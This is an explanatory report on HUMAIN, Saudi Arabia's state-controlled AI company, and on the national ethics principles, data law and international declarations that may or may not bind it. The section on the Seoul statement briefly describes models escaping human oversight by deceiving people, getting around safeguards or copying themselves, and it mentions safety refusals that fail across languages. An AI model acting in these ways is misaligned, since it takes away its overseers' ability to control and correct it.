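# HUMAIN and Saudi Arabia's AI governance: ethics principles, international commitments and the company's own safety promises

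## HUMAIN and the authorities that oversee AI in Saudi Arabia

HUMAIN is a Saudi artificial intelligence company that the state controls through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, announced its launch on 12 May 2025. The company builds data centres, sells computing power, develops Arabic language models and makes AI products for businesses, ministries and the public.

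Saudi Arabia has no law written specifically for AI and has announced no plan to pass one, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. HUMAIN is still subject to a general data protection law, ethics guidance from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), international declarations that the Saudi government has joined, and the company's own promises about its conduct. Some of these can lead to fines, while others are not binding. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the company and the officials who would hold it to these commitments, because the Crown Prince chairs both SDAIA and the Public Investment Fund (PIF) and, at least at its launch, also chaired HUMAIN.

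### The company and its products

PIF presented HUMAIN as a single company that would invest and operate across the whole AI business, from buying hardware to selling finished services, in the launch release that OMalia (2025) circulated on the fund's behalf in *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*. Much of the company already existed. HUMAIN absorbed the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which PIF also owned, and the SDAIA team that developed language models. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* reported that it also took on specialists from two other Saudi technology firms, Aramco Digital and Tonomus.

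HUMAIN's largest plans are for data centres. It wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. It is borrowing to build this capacity, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 9 November. Its partners include the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, the cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and the American AI developer xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Its customers include government bodies such as the Ministry of Commerce, which has adopted a HUMAIN computing cluster that runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026).

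Members of the public are more likely to encounter the company through HUMAIN Chat, a chatbot that runs on ALLaM, the company's Arabic large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write and answer questions). In May, HUMAIN (2026) and Amazon Web Services announced HUMAIN ONE as an operating system for businesses to build, deploy and govern AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company also sells a line of computers called Horizon.

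HUMAIN is a developer when it trains ALLaM, an operator when it runs the chatbot, and an infrastructure provider when it rents chips to customers. A safety promise about one of these roles may not cover the others. For example, a promise to test ALLaM for dangerous behaviour would not specify what customers may train or run in HUMAIN's data centres.

### Who owns HUMAIN

Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, now owns 49% of HUMAIN, and PIF keeps the other 51%. The two announced the closing of the deal in a joint statement on 1 November 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) reported the statement that day, and Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026) reprinted it. Aramco bought the stake through a wholly owned subsidiary. It is contributing about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along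 with AI, computing and digital assets, and expects to use HUMAIN's infrastructure in its own industrial operations.

The deal brings in a lot of money but no owner from outside the state. That could change if HUMAIN sells shares to the public. In September 2026, Arab News described preparations for a possible stock market listing, with no definite timetable or size. Private shareholders would have their own reasons to ask about legal and safety risks, and a listed company has to answer some of those questions publicly.

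### ALLaM began at SDAIA

In May 2024, a year before HUMAIN existed, IBM's *SDAIA launches ALLaM on watsonx* (2024) presented ALLaM as SDAIA's own open-source model, available to customers of IBM's AI platform. A smaller version is now on HUMAIN's account at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but its documentation, HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, still credits the National Center for AI, which is part of SDAIA.

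It is harder to say how much of the current model, ALLaM 34B, is SDAIA's work. In its launch announcement, HUMAIN described the model as building on those that the National Center for AI had released. Middle East AI News reported that its developers had trained it from scratch. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a research paper, gives a third account, in which SDAIA introduced the ALLaM family and HUMAIN then adopted the 34B model for its chatbot. The first two accounts are compatible, because a team can train a new model from scratch while reusing the data and methods behind an old one, and this team had moved from SDAIA to HUMAIN.

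The history matters more than the exact division of labour. If SDAIA ever had to examine ALLaM, its officials would be examining a product line that their own institution started and former colleagues now run.

### What SDAIA and the other authorities do

King Salman created SDAIA on 30 August 2019 by Royal Order A/471. The order, translated in Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), links the authority directly to the Prime Minister, makes the Deputy Prime Minister head of its board and has the Prime Minister appoint the other members. It places three bodies under SDAIA: the National Center for AI, the National Data Management Office, which handles data rules, and the National Information Center, which operates national data infrastructure. A companion decree filled the first board with the ministers of interior, commerce, finance, communications and economy, the national security adviser, and the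 heads of General Intelligence and State Security.

The royal order includes little about powers. Those came in December 2019 with Council of Ministers Resolution 292, which made SDAIA the country's main authority for all data and AI matters. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* lists regulation, development, oversight and coordination across sectors as parts of that role. SDAIA's description of its own mandate, given in English in Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI*, adds "operation, research, and innovation". SDAIA is therefore supposed to develop and operate AI as well as regulate it.

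It also has growth targets to meet. According to DGA Group's summary of the national strategy that guides its work, Saudi Arabia should rank among the world's top 15 AI nations, attract around $20 billion in data and AI investment and support 300 startups by 2030. An official who slows down the national AI company for safety reasons makes those targets harder to meet.

SDAIA's strongest legal power is over data protection. It oversees the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), the kingdom's binding law on handling personal data (Arab News, *Saudi AI authority to boost global data protection efforts*, 2026). Two other regulators have smaller roles in AI. The National Cybersecurity Authority sets security controls and monitors compliance, and the Digital Government Authority sets standards for public bodies' digital services and procurement, which could affect what HUMAIN sells to ministries.

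The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) does more to promote AI than to oversee it. In MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026), its minister, Abdullah Alswaha, speaks of the kingdom's progress in computing, investment and talent. The ministry has also signed an agreement with HUMAIN to develop AI infrastructure, look for investment opportunities and produce specialised studies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom's AI Infrastructure* (2026). The communications minister had a seat on SDAIA's first board. If the office still comes with that seat, the head of a ministry that partners with HUMAIN also helps to direct the company's regulator.

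### The shared chairman

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and SDAIA's board. PIF (2026) identified him as its chairman in April, when its board approved a new five-year strategy. After the cabinet designated 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, thanked the Crown Prince as chairman of SDAIA's board. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* carried the statement in English, and the newspaper Okaz carried it in Arabic.

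PIF's launch release of May 2025 describes HUMAIN as "Chaired by HRH the Crown Prince". PIF and Aramco did not name a chairman when they closed their deal in November 2026, so it is unclear who has chaired the board since Aramco bought in. The answer would make only a modest difference to who controls the company, because the Crown Prince chairs PIF, which owns 51%.

The Crown Prince's position at SDAIA has also become stronger than the 2019 order seems to have envisaged. In 2019, SDAIA reported to the King as prime minister, and the Crown Prince, then deputy prime minister, chaired its board. The Crown Prince has since become prime minister and kept the chair, so SDAIA now reports to the head of its own board, who also appoints the other members.

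There was a second overlap at a lower level. According to Constellation Research's *HE Prof Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, SDAIA's president, Alghamdi, was also appointed chairman of SCAI. PIF later moved that company into HUMAIN.

If HUMAIN Chat exposed its users' private conversations, SDAIA would have to investigate, demand records, decide whether HUMAIN had broken the PDPL and perhaps impose a penalty. At each step, its officials would be acting against a company in which their own chairman has a stake as head of the fund that owns it, and possibly as head of the company itself. Even without orders to be lenient, they could see that a finding against HUMAIN would embarrass him. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) calls SDAIA "an independent governmental entity", which may be accurate in the sense that it belongs to no ministry, but SDAIA is not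 independent of the person who controls HUMAIN.

Central control could also favour safety. A regulator may spend years on consultations and appeals before it can change what a powerful private company does. The Crown Prince could make voluntary guidance compulsory for HUMAIN with one instruction, without needing a binding law. He would have reasons to do so, since HUMAIN depends on foreign chips and partners, hopes to export its services and may want to sell shares. A serious failure would lose the state money and damage its reputation.

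This is a good argument that HUMAIN could comply quickly, but a weaker one that it will, because the same chairman could waive a requirement just as quickly and outsiders might never learn which he had done. An enforcement record would help settle this, but Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, found limited public information about fines or notable proceedings under the PDPL, which was then still new. The concern therefore rests on how the institutions are structured, not on evidence that SDAIA has treated HUMAIN leniently.

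### Four kinds of commitment

The commitments that might apply to HUMAIN come in four kinds, and public discussion often runs them together under the word "governance".

Binding law is the strongest form of oversight. The main Saudi example is the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), with fines of up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million) that can double for a repeat offence. Even the doubled fine is about a thousandth of the cash Aramco is putting into HUMAIN in 2026. Since the state controls both of HUMAIN's shareholders, it would also bear much of the cost. Binding law can also come from abroad, for instance through conditions the United States attaches to a licence for exporting advanced chips to HUMAIN.

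Official guidance sets out how a government would like organisations to behave. It includes SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles and its 2026 National AI Risk Management Framework, a method for finding, scoring and treating the risks of an AI system. Gowling WLG describe the framework as applying to every government and private organisation in the kingdom, while DGA Group classify it as non-binding. Both descriptions can be true, since guidance can apply to every organisation without requiring any of them to follow it. Guidance can later become binding, and DGA Group expect binding rules to follow in time. A draft under consultation has even less force than official guidance.

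Saudi Arabia joined the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models in November 2023. Such declarations are promises between governments about what they intend to do. They place no duty on a company, even one owned by a participating government, unless that government turns them into a law or an instruction.

A company can choose how far to follow its own policy, unless it repeats the policy's promises in a contract or a regulator treats breaking them as deception. Such policies can still be more precise than any law. The leading example is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

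Labels alone do not show how strong a commitment is, since a vague law may achieve less than a precise policy. Four questions get closer:

- Who is bound: the state, every organisation in the country, or HUMAIN by name?
- What is promised, and is it specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it has happened?
- Who checks, and does the checker answer to the same people as the company?
- What follows a breach?

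The PDPL addresses each question. It binds organisations that handle personal data, sets duties for how they do so, makes SDAIA responsible for supervising them and provides for fines. Supervision is its weak point, for the reasons above. The risk framework covers the second question well because it lays out a five-phase procedure, including a scoring grid that multiplies likelihood by impact. But it leaves each organisation to assess its own systems, and because it is non-binding guidance, there is no penalty for organisations that don't.

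## SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles and how far they bind HUMAIN

SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles cover every organisation in Saudi Arabia that develops or adopts AI, including HUMAIN, but they carry no penalties. HUMAIN could disregard most of them without breaking any law. The main exceptions are duties about personal data that the PDPL also imposes.

### From the 2022 draft to the 2023 text

SDAIA began work on the principles in 2021, according to its spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026). It released a draft for public consultation in September 2022, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reported. The final text followed a year later. Its main addition was a section that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* (2023).

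Lawyers number this final text differently. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* counts the consultation draft as the first version, while Chambers calls the 2023 text itself the first. SDAIA's Arabic original, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), matches Chambers' numbering, with "First edition" on its cover. Both numbers refer to the same document, so a company that claims to follow "version 2.0" has not committed to a newer text.

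### What the seven principles ask of a developer

SDAIA divides an AI project into four stages: planning and design, data preparation, building and testing, and deployment and monitoring. It then sets out what each principle requires at these stages. For a company that trains a language model, the main requests are these:

- Fairness: look for bias in the data and the algorithm, choose a measure of fairness and an acceptable threshold, and record the reasons if the model misses it. Sensitive personal characteristics should stay out of the model's inputs unless the developer can justify including them.
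- Privacy and security: assess the effect on privacy before using personal data, use as little of it as possible, and protect the data and the model from intruders. SDAIA specifically mentions model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
- Humanity: build systems that respect human rights and Saudi cultural values and that do not deceive or manipulate people.
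- Social and environmental benefits: consider possible harm to society and the environment at the design stage, and keep assessing it after launch.
- Reliability and safety: make sure the system does what its designers intended, copes with unexpected situations and resists malicious use. People must oversee any system that makes irreversible or life-and-death decisions.
- Transparency and explainability: make automated decisions traceable, explain them to the people they affect, provide a way to complain, and keep a record of faults and data leaks.
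- Accountability and responsibility: name the people who answer for each important decision, and let authorised users step in and override the system.

Most of these principles let the developer set the standard. HUMAIN could choose a lenient fairness threshold for ALLaM, meet it and truthfully report that it had followed the fairness principle. In the humanity principle, SDAIA pairs human rights with Saudi cultural values but does not explain what a developer should do when they conflict. An Arabic chatbot that answers questions about religion or politics will often run into such conflicts.

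A much more specific line, under reliability and safety, is that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Outsiders who knew about a product could judge whether it broke this rule. The rule is one of the more consequential in the document because HUMAIN sells to government bodies.

### The four levels of risk

SDAIA places no restrictions on systems with little or no risk, such as spam filters, and only recommends that they follow the principles. Limited-risk systems are subject to the principles. High-risk systems, meaning those that endanger fundamental human rights, must also go through conformity assessments (checks against set requirements) and take account of the relevant laws. SDAIA does not allow systems whose risk it considers unacceptable, such as those used for social scoring, exploiting children, or distorting people's behaviour in ways that could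 cause physical or psychological harm.

The levels resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, but the Act lists high-risk uses and backs its rules with fines. SDAIA's section on risk levels doesn't list high-risk uses, name a body to carry out the conformity assessments, or set a penalty for running a prohibited system. In practice, a developer has to decide for itself which level its product belongs to.

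### Who checks

SDAIA asks each organisation to give four people responsibility for AI ethics. The head of the organisation or its chief data officer approves an ethics plan and an annual report. A compliance officer leads the strategy, and a Responsible AI Officer runs the day-to-day work, including targets and staff training. An AI System Assessor audits the organisation's systems and any it buys. The organisation appoints the assessor, which can be an outside firm, so HUMAIN would choose its own auditor.

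The basic tool is a self-assessment checklist, with 28 questions on planning and design alone. The questions include whether the organisation has a plan to stop the system or intervene when it does not work as required, and whether the design discourages people from trusting the system too much.

Organisations can also choose to register with SDAIA, which regularly measures compliance only for those that do. It looks at their progress through the checklist, the results of internal or external assessments, and their own targets. It can then recommend improvements and award badges that reflect how mature a product's or organisation's practices are.

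It is not publicly clear whether HUMAIN has registered or holds a badge for any of its products, though lacking a badge would not be a breach. A badge would be some evidence that the company had done the work, but only limited evidence if SDAIA had relied on HUMAIN's internal assessment.

### What SDAIA can enforce

Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* describes SDAIA as the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" for the principles, and Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* calls them the country's first legal framework for AI. But JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* finds no legally binding AI regulations in the kingdom.

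JD Supra's reading fits the text better. SDAIA uses mandatory language in places and defines the organisations covered as those that must comply. It also cites Resolution 292, which gives it the legal power to set AI policies and controls, circulate them to public and private bodies, and monitor compliance. But the provision it cites does not mention fines, and the document's chapter on compliance provides only for registration, advice and badges.

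HUMAIN's customers could give the principles more force. SDAIA asks organisations to check, before buying AI from an outside supplier, that the supplier applies AI ethics and can provide its documentation. SDAIA's checklist has a column for whether each item binds third parties. If a ministry wrote those items into a contract with HUMAIN, it could enforce them.

### What the PDPL makes binding

The PDPL has applied in full since September 2024, when a one-year grace period ended. It requires an organisation to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to tell people what it collects and why. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it or destroy it. The law's implementing regulations give an organisation 72 hours to notify SDAIA of a leak that could harm people or their data.

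Article 36 provides for a warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million for private persons and companies. HUMAIN belongs to the state but is a company rather than a government department, so the article most likely covers it. Under Article 35, anyone who discloses sensitive data, such as health records, to harm someone or for personal gain can face up to two years in prison, a fine of up to SAR 3 million, or both. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation in court.

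SDAIA's head appoints the committee that decides on Article 36 violations. A case against HUMAIN would therefore begin inside an authority whose chairman also chairs HUMAIN's majority owner, though HUMAIN could appeal the decision to a court.

The PDPL's main limitation is that it covers only personal data. If HUMAIN Chat gave dangerous medical advice or treated one group of users worse than another, the law would offer little help unless personal data was also involved. The ethics principles cover both problems but set no penalty for violations.

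### The National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA's newest guidance gives organisations a method for applying the principles. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) dates its adoption to 14 July 2026, while Gowling WLG dates its publication to April. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT* describes an earlier draft, which may explain the difference.

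Accounts also differ on the number of phases. SDAIA's announcement, in Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, lists four: defining the context, identifying and assessing risks, treating them, and monitoring. Gowling WLG counts five because it separates identification from assessment.

The framework has seven categories of risk:

- bias, discrimination and harm
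- privacy and security
- misinformation
- harmful use, such as fraud or cyberattacks
- human-machine interaction, including over-reliance and loss of human control
- socioeconomic and environmental effects
- safety and limitations, including systems that do things they were not meant to do

An organisation rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two ratings. "Rare" means a chance of less than 1% a year, and "near-certain" means 50% or more. Scores of 3 to 6 count as medium, 8 to 12 as high, and only 16 as catastrophic.

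This arithmetic works badly for rare disasters. A threat to public safety has the maximum impact of 4, but with a yearly chance of just under 1% it scores only 4 (4 × 1), which is medium. A moderate harm with a 5% chance gets the same score (2 × 2). A disaster reaches the catastrophic level only if it has at least a 50% chance of happening within a year. An organisation can still treat a medium risk seriously, but the score gives it no reason to put a small chance of mass harm ahead of an ordinary problem.

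After treating the risks, the organisation itself decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system. Arab News reported that the framework was launched to "guide" public and private bodies (*Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*, 2026), and Elshaeri described it similarly on 29 September (*Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, 2026). Gowling WLG expects its accountability principles to shape future enforcement and liability decisions, so a company that ignored the framework might later find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

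### Two drafts that could change the rules

The draft Responsible AI Policy is more likely to lead to binding duties. SDAIA consulted on it from 3 April to 3 May 2026. It would apply to government, companies, non-profit bodies and individuals. Developers would have to add tamper-resistant watermarks to all AI outputs, reduce bias by using varied data, and build in features that help users understand a model's decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). The watermark rule would be hard for a chatbot to meet, because rewording a text can remove its watermark. The draft would also require testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026).

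In September 2026, the OECD entry *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) classed the policy as binding but still "proposed or under development". According to the entry, supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected later, so adoption alone might not bring penalties.

The communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. It would allow "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil where a foreign state's law governs the data of that state or its customers. This could help HUMAIN sell computing power to foreign governments that do not want their data under Saudi law. The draft mainly deals with whose law applies to stored data and would do little to settle how safe a model must be.

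Other regulators have so far added only more guidance. The National Cybersecurity Authority took comments until 5 August 2026 on draft AI security guidelines that cover AI agents (NCA, 2026). CST, the communications regulator, describes its July guide for technology companies, *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026), as non-binding.

### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

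SDAIA's texts touch on the risks of advanced models but set no limits on them. The ethics principles call for human intervention, a plan for stopping a faulty system and protection of model weights, all of which would be useful if a powerful model behaved dangerously. But none of the seven principles calls for developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or evade human control.

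The risk framework comes closer, since it names loss of human control and cyberattacks as risks. But Gowling WLG notes that it sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. A developer could list loss of control in its risk register, rate it unlikely and do nothing more about it. The framework specifies no capability at which the developer would have to stop training or withhold a model.

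This gap may matter more for the other models in HUMAIN's data centres than for ALLaM. ALLaM 34B is small compared with the leading models, while xAI, one of HUMAIN's partners, develops much more capable ones. The principles apply to those who develop or adopt AI, and a company that only rents out chips does not clearly do either. If xAI trained a model in HUMAIN's data centres in Saudi Arabia, xAI might have duties under the principles and HUMAIN might have none.

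### An illustration: HUMAIN Chat

SDAIA's risk levels can be applied to HUMAIN's public chatbot as an illustration, though the result is not SDAIA's ruling. HUMAIN Chat does more than a spam filter, since it holds open-ended conversations and may receive private information, but it does not ordinarily decide anyone's legal rights. Limited risk is therefore the most natural classification, and it would bring the following duties.

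| Duty for HUMAIN Chat | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Have a legal basis for using personal data and tell users how the company uses it | PDPL | Binding |
| Let users see, correct or delete their personal data, subject to the law's exceptions | PDPL | Binding |
| Assess privacy risks before high-risk uses of personal data | PDPL, repeated in the principles | Binding |
| Secure personal data and report harmful leaks | PDPL, repeated in the principles | Binding |
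| Protect ALLaM's weights from theft | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
| Test answers for bias and reliability | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
| Avoid deceiving or manipulating users | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
| Keep a plan for human intervention and shutdown | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
| Explain how the system works and handle complaints about it | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
| Appoint a Responsible AI Officer and an AI System Assessor | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
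| Score risks and keep a risk register | Risk framework | Voluntary |
| Register with SDAIA and seek a badge | Ethics principles | Voluntary |
| Watermark outputs | Draft Responsible AI Policy | Voluntary unless the draft takes effect |

The classification could change depending on how HUMAIN Chat is used. If an employer used it to reject job applicants, the threat to their rights could make it a high-risk system that requires conformity assessments. If the chatbot manipulated vulnerable users into harming themselves, it could fall under SDAIA's prohibition on distorting behaviour.

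The risk framework would leave HUMAIN similar discretion, because a risk's score depends partly on how likely HUMAIN's staff think it is. Those staff could be the same people who want to launch the product. A large leak of sensitive conversations has the maximum impact rating of 4. If staff put the yearly chance at 2%, the likelihood rating is 2 and the risk score is 8, which is high. If they put it at 0.9%, the score falls to 4, which is medium.

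## The Bletchley Declaration, the Riyadh summits and Saudi Arabia's other international commitments

Saudi Arabia joined the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, a more detailed ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024, and a looser declaration in New Delhi in 2026. All three are political promises between governments and place no legal duty on HUMAIN. The kingdom was not among the first governments to sign the Paris Call of November 2026, which supports independent testing of the most capable models.

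### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. SDAIA, which oversees AI in Saudi Arabia, also represented the kingdom at the summit through its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023).

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mainly concerns frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The 28 countries and the European Union worried that people would deliberately misuse such models, and that developers might fail to keep them in line with human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic,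 harm".

Their commitments were much milder. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and keep meeting. Each country would also develop its own policies, including more transparency from developers, ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and tools for safety testing. They set no deadline for these policies and accepted that countries' approaches might differ. Saudi Arabia has issued only voluntary guidance, but it could reasonably say that this meets its commitments.

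The Bletchley Declaration's passage on developers matters most for a company like HUMAIN. The signatory governments said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, met AI companies on the summit's second day to discuss cooperation on testing. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and xAI, all now partners of HUMAIN, took part, but Saudi Arabia did not.

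### Why the declaration does not bind HUMAIN

The Bletchley Declaration is not a treaty. Governments did not have to ratify it, no institution checks whether they follow it, and it sets no penalty for those that don't. Like any declaration between governments, it could apply to HUMAIN only through a Saudi law or instruction. HUMAIN launched 18 months after the declaration and had no part in it.

State ownership does not change this, but it makes the promise easier to keep. The Saudi government controls HUMAIN, whereas the British government has to persuade or regulate private developers. Saudi Arabia has agreed that developers bear a strong responsibility for safety, and it has less excuse than most governments for leaving safety to the developer.

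The passage on developers may not cover ALLaM either. The declaration compares models with "today's most advanced models", and ALLaM 34B is well behind the leading models of 2026. If "today" means November 2023, the threshold is fixed and more models pass it every year. If the threshold rises with the technology, ALLaM probably falls below it. Either reading would cover the more capable models that HUMAIN's customers might train in its data centres, but the responsibility would fall on the customers as developers.

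### Seoul, 2024

Six months later, on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia, and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the strongest text that the kingdom has joined. Alghamdi again represented Saudi Arabia, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit* (2024).

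The ministers described severe risks much more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. They said a model might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. They also saw governments having an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", meaning tests by people outside the company, for models that companies develop in those countries and that could pose severe risks.

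They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their AI safety institutes or similar bodies would share test data and work together on guidelines for safety testing.

The ministers recognised a role in promoting outside tests but did not promise to require them. This is still the closest Saudi Arabia has come to an international promise that outsiders could check. SDAIA's later risk framework does little to carry it out, because it has no model-testing rules or capability thresholds.

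The Seoul statement could still matter for HUMAIN's data centres. If xAI trained a frontier model in one of them, the model would arguably count as developed in Saudi Arabia, and the government would have a role in promoting outside tests of it. The statement does not specify whether the data centre's owner should be involved.

Ministers also wanted testing methods to take account of different cultures and languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Arabic. Saudi Arabia could contribute to such testing because it has people who have spent years building and evaluating Arabic models.

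As at Bletchley, a smaller group met separately. The day before the ministers issued their statement, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed closer cooperation on AI safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Saudi Arabia was not among them, and it is unclear whether the organisers of either smaller meeting invited it.

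### Paris, 2025

Saudi Arabia appears not to have signed the main statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. The list of signatories published with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) names only Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan as signatories from the Middle East and North Africa. The two sources disagree about the Emirates, Egypt, Tunisia and Jordan, so neither is conclusive, but both omit Saudi Arabia.

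Saudi Arabia's decision not to sign the statement is weak evidence of its attitude to safety. The participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but agreed to nothing new on safety testing. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it either.

### New Delhi, 2026

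Saudi Arabia did endorse the declaration from the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

The declaration has so many supporters partly because it requires little of them. Nearly every initiative in it is explicitly voluntary, and the section on security and trust does not mention safety testing. That section does recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may use. The declaration also stresses the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which would leave HUMAIN to decide for itself what to do.

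The Saudi government presented its endorsement of the New Delhi AI Declaration mainly in terms of development. It linked the declaration to Vision 2030, its plan to make the economy less dependent on oil, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*.

### The Paris Call, November 2026

The Paris Call returned to frontier AI with stronger commitments. Governments and companies that signed it on 9 November 2026 agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities would oversee compliance, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control,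 including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The text requires developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it sets no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked effective means of enforcement.

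The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, including Saudi Arabia's neighbour Bahrain. The Dutch government's list a day later had nine, after Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined. Saudi Arabia was on neither list, though the call remains open for it to sign.

Saudi Arabia's foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, was in Paris that same day for a session on frontier AI with the G7 group of wealthy democracies, according to Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI* (2026). There is no public explanation of why Saudi Arabia did not sign. Many other governments, including the United States, did not sign either.

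| Statement | Did Saudi Arabia join? | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Part of developers' responsibility; governments to develop tools |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | Governments to promote outside evaluations and work on guidelines |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Apparently not | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | None, though it mentions shared benchmarks |
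| Paris Call, 2026 | Not by 10 November | Independent evaluation, with qualifications |

Saudi Arabia joined the Seoul statement, which deals with testing, but its record has weakened since then. It joined only one of the three later texts, and that one has no provision for safety testing.

### At the United Nations

Saudi officials have continued to call for stronger safeguards. The kingdom planned to attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI governance dialogue* (2026). On 25 November, 16 days after the Paris Call, Fares Al-Otaibi, the acting head of the Saudi mission to the UN, addressed a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. He wanted human oversight to remain a fundamental principle and called for clear disclosure of AI systems' capabilities, limits and risks, according to Obaid's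 *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* (2026).

Developers who signed the Paris Call had promised almost the same disclosure. Al-Otaibi's speech suggests that the kingdom does not object to the idea in principle, but a Security Council speech binds the government even less than a signature would.

### The Global AI Summits in Riyadh

SDAIA has organised three Global AI Summits (GAIN Summits) in Riyadh. Each had results beyond its speeches, but none set binding safety rules for companies.

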